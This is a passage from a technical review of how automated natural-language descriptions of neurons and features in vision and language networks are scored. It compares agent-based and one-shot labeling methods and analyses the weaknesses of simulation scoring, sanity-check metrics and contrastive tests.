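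SigLIP's guesses stand in for the concept labels, which are unknown until people supply them. The program draws each image using SigLIP's guesses with 80% probability and purely at random with 20% probability. An image that was 100 times as likely to be picked as in a random draw then counts for a hundredth as much, which keeps the estimate right on average even where SigLIP guesses badly. The random part gives every image some chance of selection and keeps any image from counting for more than five times its normal weight. In tests on units with known concepts, this method's error was about a seventh of random sampling's when SigLIP recognized the concept almost perfectly, and about the same as random sampling's when SigLIP did little better than chance.

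The raters, who worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, also made mistakes on about 23% of their judgments. Suppose that 50 images in 1,000 contain a concept and three people judge each image. A majority vote would find about 43 of the 50, but it would also accept about 128 of the 950 images without the concept, so most of its positive labels would be wrong.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to turn the votes into a probability. The calculation starts from a prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone votes, and updates it according to how often raters are wrong. With a prior of 5%, three yes votes out of three give a probability of 66%, two give 15%, and one gives 1.5%. They pooled the votes once with this fixed prior for every image and once with SigLIP's estimate as the prior.

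Importance sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and Bayesian pooling cut the number of ratings per image by about 3. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that the two together cut the total number of ratings by a factor of about 40.

### Results

Oikarinen and colleagues first scored eight methods automatically, using SigLIP instead of the raters. MAIA did better than MILAN, with correlations of 0.140 against 0.092 in ResNet-50 and 0.150 against 0.019 in the ViT. This agrees with MIT CSAIL's own results. But CLIP-Dissect scored higher than MAIA in both networks, at 0.190 and 0.185.

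Five methods advanced to the human study, including MAIA, CLIP-Dissect, Linear Explanations and INVERT. INVERT looks for the concept whose images the unit's activations best separate from all other images. It measures this separation by AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it.

The fifth was Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), from Bai, Iyer and colleagues' *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024). One model captions the unit's exemplars, and a language model summarizes the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the program chooses a candidate mainly by how strongly its pictures activate the unit. Because it runs this one fixed experiment, DnD is not a pure one-shot labeler, but it never uses the result to revise its candidates.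 In Bai and colleagues' tests, the experiment raised the average human rating of the descriptions slightly, from 3.84 to 3.97 on a scale of 1 to 5.

The study covered 100 randomly chosen units in the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of ViT-B/16. Its numbers changed considerably between the first version in 2025 and the final one, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. The correlations in this table are averages over both networks and both priors.

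| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Images per description | 90 | 180 |
| Raters per image | 2 | 3 |
| Rater error rate | 13% | 23% |
| Cost of the study | $720 | $2,160 |
| Estimated cost without the new techniques | $108,000 | $90,000 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 | 0.163 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 | 0.122 |
| INVERT | 0.122 | 0.106 |
| DnD | 0.120 | 0.095 |
| MAIA | 0.125 | 0.092 |

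Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect ranked first and second in both versions, while MAIA fell from third to last. The three lowest scores are close together in each version, so their order means little.

All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.2 means that the description accounts for only 4% of the variation in the unit's activations. Many of the ResNet-50 units respond to several things, which partly explains the low scores. One activates for both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept can predict its activations well. A few ViT units were much easier to describe, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats, and their best descriptions scored above 0.5.

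### Why MAIA scored low

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why MAIA and DnD, which both rely on language models, did not beat simpler methods. Both methods focus on images that activate the unit strongly, so their descriptions may be too specific to cover weaker activations. The quality of their descriptions may also vary more from unit to unit. For one unit, MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was the best description from any method. For other units, MAIA's descriptions were too narrow or missed the concept, and sometimes it returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which a rater can't look for in a picture.

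The first reason is plausible but incomplete, because CLIP-Dissect also relies on strongly activating images and still came second. Its labels are single common words, which are less likely to be too specific than a phrase like "fluffy and textured animal tails". MAIA's problem may partly be that its descriptions are too detailed. An agent could correct this by testing broader descriptions as well as narrower ones.

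The study's figures give little support to the second reason. In the automated test on ResNet-50, MAIA's average score had a standard error of 0.009 over 100 units, which implies that individual scores typically varied by about 0.09 around the average. CLIP-Dissect's standard error of 0.002 over 2,048 units implies the same spread. In the ViT, the spreads are about 0.21 for MAIA and 0.22 for CLIP-Dissect. MAIA's scores were lower but not noticeably more uneven. The runs that ended without a description are better evidence of inconsistency, although the researchers repeated them before scoring.

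### Was the comparison fair to MAIA?

Members of the UCSD group had invented CLIP-Dissect, DnD and Linear Explanations, three of the five methods compared. That is a reason for caution, but DnD and MAIA finished close together at the bottom. DnD had easily beaten CLIP-Dissect in an earlier study by its developers, in which raters saw only exemplars.

The choice of measure is a more serious concern. When Linear Explanations is limited to one concept, minimizing its squared error is roughly the same as finding the concept that correlates best with the activations. The study then ranked the methods by correlation, on largely the same images. This gave Linear Explanations much the same advantage that MAIA had in MIT CSAIL's predictive test. The result is still informative, because it is reasonable to want a description to predict activations across a whole dataset, but part of the lead comes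 from the match between the method and the test.

SigLIP also influenced both the descriptions and the scores. Linear Explanations chose its descriptions from concept labels that SigLIP supplied. SigLIP then helped pick the images for the raters and, in half of the results, served as the prior, which can decide a close vote. When two of three raters say yes, the fixed prior gives the concept a probability of 15%, but a SigLIP prior of 50% raises it to 77%. Oikarinen and Weng had themselves warned that a description and its score should come from different models, because a shared misunderstanding would inflate the score. Different versions of SigLIP probably share many misunderstandings.

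The results with the fixed prior show how much this matters, because SigLIP is not used there to determine whether a concept is present. The table gives the correlations from the final version of the study.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, fixed prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
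| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

With the fixed prior, Linear Explanations beats MAIA by 0.042 on average. That is nearly four standard errors if the errors are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. CLIP-Dissect beats MAIA by 0.026, a little over two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. The lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect shrinks to 0.016 and could easily be due to chance, as could MAIA's deficit against INVERT and DnD. SigLIP's influence therefore makes it uncertain which one-shot labeler is best, but not whether the best ones beat MAIA.

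Two other results also favor one-shot labelers. In the automated test, a version of Linear Explanations that used human labels instead of SigLIP's scored 0.179 in ResNet-50 and 0.270 in the ViT, still well ahead of MAIA. SigLIP did the scoring in that test but had no part in writing this version's descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues also used the descriptions to find ResNet-50 units that could serve as classifiers for new sets of pictures, and measured how well each unit picked out its class. Linear Explanations found the best units on average, followed by CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and DnD. This test doesn't need SigLIP scores, but the differences were small and MAIA was not included.

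The fixed prior has its own drawback, since it relies entirely on noisy ratings. In a trial on ten units with known ImageNet labels, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description, and the main study collected 540. The trial may overstate SigLIP's accuracy on less familiar concepts, because the units' descriptions were ordinary class names, which SigLIP recognizes well. The raters also disagreed often. Their agreement was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the ViT, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they rated some of the images from the trial. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may favor simple descriptions over ones that take specialist knowledge to apply.

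The study tested only late layers of two classifiers. That was probably fair to MAIA, whose lead over MILAN was largest in late layers. But the study doesn't show how the methods compare on units that respond to edges and textures, or on sparse autoencoder features. Oikarinen and colleagues think that methods using language models might do better on sparse autoencoder features, because each feature tends to respond to one thing and its exemplars are more representative.

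The limit of one concept per description hurt Linear Explanations more than it hurt INVERT. In the automated test, allowing several concepts raised the score of Linear Explanations from 0.241 to 0.377 in ResNet-50 and from 0.297 to 0.349 in the ViT. INVERT's score rose in ResNet-50 but fell in the ViT.

The UCSD group ran MAIA on GPT-4o, which is newer and cheaper than the GPT-4V used in the original. They describe GPT-4o as the better performer, so the change is unlikely to explain MAIA's low score. The study shows that the 2024 version of MAIA did not justify its cost on these units, but it cannot show that experiments are useless, because MAIA differs from its competitors in much more than whether it runs experiments.

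### An iterative method that beat CLIP-Dissect

A simpler experimenting method has done better against some of the same competitors. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten concepts, half ImageNet classes that activate the unit strongly and half random. Given the scores so far, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes a new concept. An image generator draws five pictures of the concept, and its score is the unit's average activation on them. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader concept that covers the three best. The highest-scoring concept overall becomes the label. For one unit, the method moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more.

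Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 units in each of six networks. On a contrastive test with generated pictures, LINE's average AUC was 0.95, compared with about 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for DnD. LINE chooses its labels by how a unit responds to generated pictures, so this test suits it.

Another measure was the correlation between the units' activations and SigLIP's rating of how well each image fits the label. In the four ResNet networks, the average correlation was 0.058 for DnD, 0.056 for LINE, 0.033 for INVERT and 0.032 for CLIP-Dissect, so LINE's ten rounds of experiments did no better than DnD's single round. LINE came first in the other two networks, but a bug in DnD's code affected DnD's results there.

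Zaigrajew and colleagues found that DnD scored higher than CLIP-Dissect, while the UCSD group found the reverse in its automated test, even though both groups used SigLIP and the same layer of ResNet-50. One possible cause is that the UCSD group converted SigLIP's ratings into probabilities that a concept is present, while Zaigrajew's team used similarity scores. The main comparison by Zaigrajew's team includes neither MAIA nor Linear Explanations, so it gives no direct evidence about which is better.

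## Simulation scoring and the errors it can miss

The UCSD group ranked labeling methods by how well their descriptions predicted a unit's activations across a whole dataset. OpenAI also scores descriptions by correlation, but on a small sample of text, half of it chosen for activating the unit strongly. On such a sample, a description can score well by accounting only for the unit's peaks. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough. The answer affects the comparison between agents and one-shot labelers, because experiments mainly serve to narrow descriptions that fit the peaks but are otherwise too broad.

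### How the score works

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023 to grade the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. It has four steps:

1. The program picks ten new excerpts of 64 tokens each. Five contain some of the neuron's highest activations, and five are random.
2. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, reads the description and an excerpt. For each token, it predicts the neuron's activation on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10.
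3. The program looks up the probability that the simulator gives to each of the eleven numbers and takes the average, so a prediction can be 3.4.
4. It pools the tokens from all ten excerpts and computes the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are the averages, the score is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

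A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction unrelated to the activations scores about 0. The size of the predictions doesn't matter, so a simulator that predicted half the true activation for every token would also score 1.

The formula gives strong activations the most weight. Suppose a neuron's description is "city names" and the text is "She flew to Paris on Monday". The simulator predicts 9 for "Paris" and 0 for the other five words. If the neuron's real activations are 10 for "Paris" and 3 for "Monday", the score is 0.95, although the description doesn't cover days. If "Monday" also reached 10, the score would be 0.63.

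The ten-point scale can also hide weaker activations. It depends on the unit's maximum, so one extreme value squeezes the rest together, as Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. If a unit's activations mostly lie between 2 and 8 but reach 50 once, nearly all of them become 0, 1 or 2.

OpenAI also used a second score, based on the network's output. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call it the gold standard. The program replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the network's predictions of the next token change. It then does the same with the neuron's average activation in place of the real ones:

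ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations / change with average activation)

The ablation score is 1 if replacing a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 if it does no better than replacing them with their average. To score well, the predictions need the right scale as well as the right pattern. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI relied mostly on correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

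### OpenAI's results in 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI published scores for descriptions that year's GPT-4 wrote of neurons in a 2019 network. The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses OpenAI's data. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Of the 307,200 neurons, more than 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said most of these were "not very interesting". Scores were lower in deeper layers and larger networks.

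Descriptions by human contractors scored higher than GPT-4's but still scored poorly. GPT-4 was also worse than people at simulating neurons from descriptions. A low score could therefore mean that the description was wrong, that the simulator misapplied it, or that no short description fit the neuron.

One experiment suggests that the third cause was important. OpenAI's researchers searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe than single neurons. They alternated between describing a combination and adjusting it to fit the description better. In the layer they tested, the average score rose from 0.147 for single neurons to 0.718 for these combinations. But they optimized the combinations for this score, so any weakness in the score would inflate the 0.718 figure.

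OpenAI also considered whether GPT-4 might write descriptions that helped another copy of GPT-4 but meant little to a person. It found that people tended to prefer the higher-scoring descriptions, which makes this unlikely. Their preference is weaker evidence that the descriptions were accurate, because people can also prefer a description that is too broad.

OpenAI included the strongest excerpts for two reasons. Most neurons activate rarely, so random text may contain almost nothing to predict. Many neurons are also polysemantic, and no short description can cover everything they respond to. Atkinson and Feucht explain that OpenAI still wanted to know how well the method would work if someone solved that problem, for instance by finding better units. OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". On that reading, a description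 can score highly and still be wrong about most of the neuron's activity.

### High-scoring descriptions on new text

Huang and colleagues tested how often this happens in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of OpenAI's results. They built two sets of sentences for each sampled description.

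The first set measured precision. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron activated on them. The second set measured recall. The researchers searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each phrase fitted the description. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

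Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. On average, more than a third of the phrases that fit a description did not activate the neuron, and half of the phrases that did activate it did not fit the description. The average F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.56. One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and another described as responding to color words activated on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

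These descriptions did much better than randomly paired neurons and descriptions, which had an average F1 of 0.00. But they were much less accurate than simulation scores above 0.8 imply. Among the 300, higher simulation scores did not go with higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). This correlation is weaker evidence against simulation scoring than it seems, because all 300 descriptions scored between 0.8 and 1, and even a good measure may fail to rank cases that it rates almost equally.

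The test was harsh for two reasons. Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, so weak responses counted as much as peaks, and a description that covered every peak could still have low recall. The neurons' high scores were also partly luck, because each score came from only ten excerpts, and picking the highest of 307,200 such scores tends to pick lucky ones.

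A study by Lee and colleagues gives an idea of how much luck affects scores. They took neurons whose original scores were above 0.35, had GPT-4 describe them again, and scored the new descriptions with GPT-3.5 as the simulator. The new scores averaged only 0.23. The weaker simulator explains part of the drop, but for randomly chosen neurons it lowered the average only from about 0.15 to 0.12.

Vague wording in the descriptions also caused problems. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover pizza toppings, all Italian food, or both. Huang and colleagues left out ambiguous test sentences, but the precision of such a description still depends on how broadly someone reads it, and the simulator also has to choose a reading.

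### Why the sample hides broad descriptions

Luck and harsh counting explain part of the gap, but the sample of excerpts has a more basic flaw. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary neuron that activates only on "2000" and a description, "years 2000 and 2001", that is half wrong. The error can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the excerpts. The top five would include it only by accident, because it doesn't activate the neuron. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that it appears in any of the five random excerpts, so the description would nearly always get a perfect score.

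A slightly larger example shows the effect on the correlation. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on 10 of 1,000 inputs and 0 on the rest. One description fits exactly those 10 inputs. A second is too broad and also fits 10 of the inactive inputs. A third is too narrow and fits only 5 of the 10 active ones. The table compares each description's correlation over the whole dataset with its correlation over the 10 active inputs plus 10 random others.

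| Description | Recall | Precision | Correlation, all 1,000 inputs | Correlation, top 10 and random 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Too broad | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1 in about 90% of samples |
| Too narrow | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

For the broad description, the average activation is 0.01, the average concept label is 0.02, and both are 1 on a hundredth of the inputs. The correlation over all inputs is therefore

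(0.01 − 0.01 × 0.02) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 0.70

Over the whole dataset, the broad and narrow descriptions score about equally badly. In the small sample, the narrow one scores even worse, while the broad one usually looks perfect because ten random inputs have only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten inputs in the dataset that it gets wrong. Even if one is included, the correlation falls only to 0.90.

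For a unit that is either on or off and rarely on, the correlation over all inputs is close to √(precision × recall). The average precision and recall that Huang and colleagues measured give a correlation of about 0.57. This estimate is rough because real activations vary in strength and the test sentences were not a random sample of text, but it suggests why descriptions that scored above 0.8 on ten excerpts did much worse on a wider range of phrases.

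Giving each random input more weight, since ten of them represent 990, wouldn't be enough alone to correct for the oversampling in such a small sample. The broad description would still get a perfect score in 90% of cases, and in most of the others a single wrong input would count 99 times and lower the correlation to 0.29. The correction works better with more inputs, or with a way to find the informative ones, such as the importance sampling in *Beyond Top Activations*.

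MIT CSAIL mainly criticizes one-shot labelers for their low precision, which top-and-random sampling conceals. If an agent ran experiments and narrowed its description from "animals" to "dogs", its score would hardly change. Simulation scores on such samples may therefore understate any benefit of running experiments.

*NeuronScope* (2026), a multi-agent system for describing polysemantic neurons, still uses simulation scoring. It measures the quality of a description by the correlation between simulated and real activations on held-out text. How well this works depends on what the text contains.

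### Two sanity checks for scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng built a general test of scoring methods from the two errors in the example, descriptions that are too broad and descriptions that are too narrow. They start with a unit whose correct description is known, introduce controlled errors into the concept labels, and check whether the score falls. As before, a is the list of the unit's activations on n inputs, c is the list of concept labels, and s(a, c) is the score. Let m be the number of inputs that have the concept.

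The Missing Labels test imitates a description that is too narrow. It deletes about half of the positive labels at random:

c⁻ᵢ = cᵢ with probability 1/2, otherwise 0

The Extra Labels test imitates a description that is too broad. It keeps all the positive labels and adds about as many again on random inputs:

c⁺ᵢ = 1 if cᵢ = 1; otherwise c⁺ᵢ = 1 with probability m / (n − m), and 0 if not

After rescaling the score to run from 0 to 1, each test computes the average change over many random versions of the damaged labels, written c* here:

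Δs = E[s(a, c*)] − s(a, c)

A unit counts as a success if its score falls by more than 0.001, which is a lenient threshold. A scoring method passes if it succeeds for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units as well as on ideal ones whose activations match the concept exactly. The real units came from eight settings in vision and language models, and the ideal ones were active on anywhere from half of all inputs to one in 10,000.

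The broad description in the 1,000-input example is what the Extra Labels test produces on average for an ideal unit, and the narrow one is what the Missing Labels test produces. Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on 18 metrics, including several that need a short definition:

- Cosine similarity works like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision and recall over every possible cut-off for the concept labels.
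- Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank.
- AUC is the probability that a random active input has a higher concept label than a random inactive one. Inverse AUC is the version that INVERT uses.
- Mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on the others.

The table gives success rates on real units, except in the last column, which comes from a separate test on units with known functions. A perfect score on that test is 1.

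| Metric | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Passes both | Known units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes | 0.81 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes | 0.81 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | no | 0.66 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | no | 0.34 |
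| Spearman | 64.1% | 49.2% | no | 0.09 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no | 0.67 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no | 0.77 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no | 0.80 |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | no | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | no | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no | 0.72 |

Only the first five metrics in the table pass. Of the four metrics not in the table, two are versions of balanced accuracy, and both failed. Results for the other two were inconclusive. For example, the weighted mutual information that CLIP-Dissect uses passed with some settings and failed with others.

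Correlation is the best metric in the table when inputs are sampled uniformly, but one of the weaker ones when half the sample comes from the highest activations. On real units, this change in sampling lowers its success rate in the Extra Labels test from 99.9% to 60.3%. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% by activation and 25 random ones, a larger sample than OpenAI's ten excerpts. They explain that oversampling high activations makes correlation behave more like recall, which ignores inactive inputs.

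Most of the other failures also happen because concepts are rare. If a unit is active on one input in 10,000, a description that fits twice as many inputs is still right about 99.99% of them, so accuracy barely changes. When the ideal units were active on more than a tenth of the inputs, every metric except recall passed the Extra Labels test. Sparse autoencoder features are designed to activate rarely, so these failures affect them more than most units.

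Mean activation difference has the opposite weakness and favors narrow descriptions. It resembles the measure in MIT CSAIL's predictive test, where the labels come from generated pictures.

Unlike the errors in these tests, the errors in real descriptions aren't random. An overly broad description of a dog-detecting unit is more likely to be "animals" than "dogs and some random pictures". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the Extra Labels test with real broader categories and got nearly identical results. They also argue that the two tests cover most ordinary mistakes. Naming only one of a polysemantic unit's concepts is a case of missing labels, and omitting a necessary context, such as writing "bird" for a unit that responds only to flying birds, is one of extra labels.

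### Units with known functions

The sanity checks only show whether a score falls when a description gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether a score picks the right description out of many. They took units whose function is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, and scored each one with its correct description and with many wrong ones. They then ranked all the pairs by score and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest.

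Correlation on the full data did best, at 0.88. With top-and-random sampling, it fell to 0.66, about the same as recall alone. Choosing between descriptions by correlation under that sampling would be no better than checking whether each description fits the unit's strongest inputs, which takes much less work.

This is good evidence against top-and-random sampling, but the exact figures may not carry over to other units, because hidden units are often polysemantic while a last-layer unit has a single intended meaning. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying too strongly on this comparison.

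They also describe the sanity checks as necessary but not sufficient: a score that fails is unreliable on its own, but one that passes may still have other faults. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both tests and comes second on known units, but adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations can change the score a great deal without making the description any better or worse.

### Uniform samples and rare units

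OpenAI had a good reason not to adopt the obvious remedy of scoring descriptions on a uniform random sample, which can miss rare features entirely. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. Ten random excerpts of 64 tokens would have at most a 6% chance of containing either one. With no active tokens, the correlation is undefined. A simpler score that counts correct yes-or-no predictions would be perfect for any description that predicted no activations, so "Socrates" would score the same as the full description.

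Zhang and Wang propose sorting a feature's inputs into low, medium and high activation, showing a language model one input from each group, and having it rank the three by activation using only the description. To test this, they made 80 artificial features and gave each a correct description and one that swapped the high and medium inputs. The ranking method scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. Predicting activations on the ten-point scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22.

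The ranking test is therefore better at checking whether a description covers moderate activations as well as peaks, but it does not obviously solve the problem of broad descriptions. The inputs that wrongly fit a broad description can be as rare as the feature itself, so an example picked from the low group will seldom be one of them. EleutherAI raises the same problem with random counterexamples in general and expects it to get worse as researchers train larger sparse autoencoders with more specific features.

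*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that simulation scoring has traditionally used only activating examples for the kind of features it studies. The score therefore can't penalize a description for also fitting text that leaves the feature inactive. The same paper had people rate how well descriptions matched given texts, and found a rank correlation of 0.60 between their ratings and the simulation scores. But people judging a description against one text at a time can't easily tell that it is too broad either, so this agreement doesn't show that simulation scoring catches the error.

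### How much the choice of examples matters

Even without bias, a score based on a few examples is noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in the scores of features from sparse autoencoders trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They repeated the scoring, changing one condition at a time, and calculated what fraction of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score, and a value near 0 would mean that the scores reflected only the changed condition or chance.

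| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The random draw of activating examples | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| The collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| The model that wrote the descriptions | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| The wording of the descriptions | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description hardly affected its simulation score when the examples stayed the same, as should be the case for a sound measure of meaning. But when the examples changed, the scores were essentially unrelated to the feature being scored. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw of examples were no more likely than chance to rank in the top ten in another.

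Average scores were much steadier than individual ones, because the noise partly cancels out over hundreds of features. Comparisons between an agent and a one-shot labeler should therefore score both on the same examples and use many units, since a single unit's simulation score is poor evidence about its description. The study tested only whether scores are repeatable, and a perfectly repeatable score could still favor broad descriptions.

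Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found another problem in OpenAI's published data. The excerpts with the highest activations come first. Chen tried a rule that ignores both the description and the text and predicts that the neuron is active throughout the first five excerpts. Over 400 neurons, the rule scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160.

A rule can do this because the correlation pools all the tokens. Chen separates the score into two parts:

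r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between predicted and real activations within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. The terms η and η̂ measure how much of the variation in the real and the predicted activations, respectively, comes from differences between excerpts. A simulator can score well on the second part by identifying which excerpts are on the right topic, even if it can't identify which words in them activate the neuron. A simulator that predicted only each excerpt's true average throughout that excerpt would score η, which was 0.288 for these neurons.

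The result means that a score of 0.2 on such a sample is possible without any word-level information about the neuron's behavior. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 ignored the descriptions, because its simulator had no information about which excerpts were the top ones, and Chen chose the rule after seeing the data. Such a sample also gives broad descriptions a second advantage, since "text about sports" may be enough to tell the top excerpts from the random ones even if the neuron responds only to the names of goalkeepers.

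On better samples, simulation does measure what a description contributes. Chen cut passages from ordinary web text at random points and scored descriptions of 49 sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small. One simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Its average score was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among the features. A second, openly available model scored 0.194 and 0.019. Most of Jev's score came from differences within passages, so it was predicting activations on particular words. Any study could easily add a run with shuffled descriptions, although it wouldn't reveal whether the right descriptions were too broad.

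Scores that take less compute can have similar shortcuts. In fuzzing, a language model sees a text with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of features, centers each activating text on the token where the feature is most active. Chen found that answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked would be right about 98% of the time, counting active and inactive texts equally, while the language models that read the descriptions were right 84% of the time. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. When Chen instead placed the marks on inactive texts at random, the rule was right 88% of the time.

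### Effects on the network's output

All these scores deal with what activates a unit. Neither they nor Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks test how the activation affects the rest of the network. Huang and colleagues tested this separately by changing activations inside GPT-2 XL.

A neuron might have the description "years". Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the network predicts 2024. The researchers record the neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is", then insert it while the network processes the original prompt. If the neuron carries the year that the network uses, the prediction should change to 2001.

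Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had such an effect, so they tested groups. They chose a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by how confidently OpenAI's method linked them to the concept, and changed the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks, changing these neurons worked about as well as changing the same number of random neurons. Only the descriptions that mentioned numbers did somewhat better.

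The network contained more suitable neurons. When Huang and colleagues instead picked neurons that activated strongly on the concept's words and weakly on other words, changing them had far more effect. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer. The descriptions and their scores had missed most of these neurons, which fits the low precision and recall in the first test.

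An intervention is a stricter test than the descriptions were meant to pass, since OpenAI said they didn't cover a neuron's effects. But the test matters to anyone who wants to use descriptions to decide which units to edit or remove. Descriptions of what activates a unit can sometimes help with that decision, as they did when Hernandez and colleagues deleted text units from an image classifier. But they had to measure the classifier's accuracy afterward to know that the deletion had helped, because a description's simulation score would not have predicted it.

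## Contrastive tests on new inputs

Simulation scoring tends to miss descriptions that are too broad, because a small sample of text rarely contains the inputs that such a description gets wrong. A contrastive test can generate those inputs. If someone describes a unit as responding to "years 2000 and 2001", a language model can write ten sentences about 2001, and if the unit doesn't activate on them, the description is too broad. The drawback is that the description then determines which inputs the test contains. Much of the evidence for MAIA comes from MIT CSAIL's predictive test, which works this way, so it matters whether such a test is fair.

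### CoSy

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, built a contrastive test for image networks that scores each description separately. It has three steps:

1. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws 50 pictures from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the description.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and a program records the unit's activation on each, averaged over the picture.
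3. The program compares the two sets of activations.

Kopf and colleagues use two measures for the third step. The first is AUC, here the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does. If a stands for the activation on one of n control photographs and b for the activation on one of m generated pictures, then

AUC = (number of pairs in which b > a) / (n × m)

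A description that told the generator nothing useful would score about 0.5. The second measure is the mean activation difference,

MAD = (b̄ − ā) / s

where b̄ and ā are the two averages and s is the standard deviation of the control activations. Dividing by s puts all units on the same scale, so units with large activations don't dominate the average as they did in MIT CSAIL's raw figures.

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output units, whose correct descriptions are the class names. In four ImageNet classifiers, the correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random names. The mean activation differences were between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct names and close to zero for random ones. Generated pictures activated the output units slightly more than real photographs of the same classes did, but the two sets of activations largely overlapped.

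These checks show that CoSy can distinguish a correct description from a completely wrong one. But most real descriptions are partly right, and both of CoSy's measures failed the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues, which used subtler errors.

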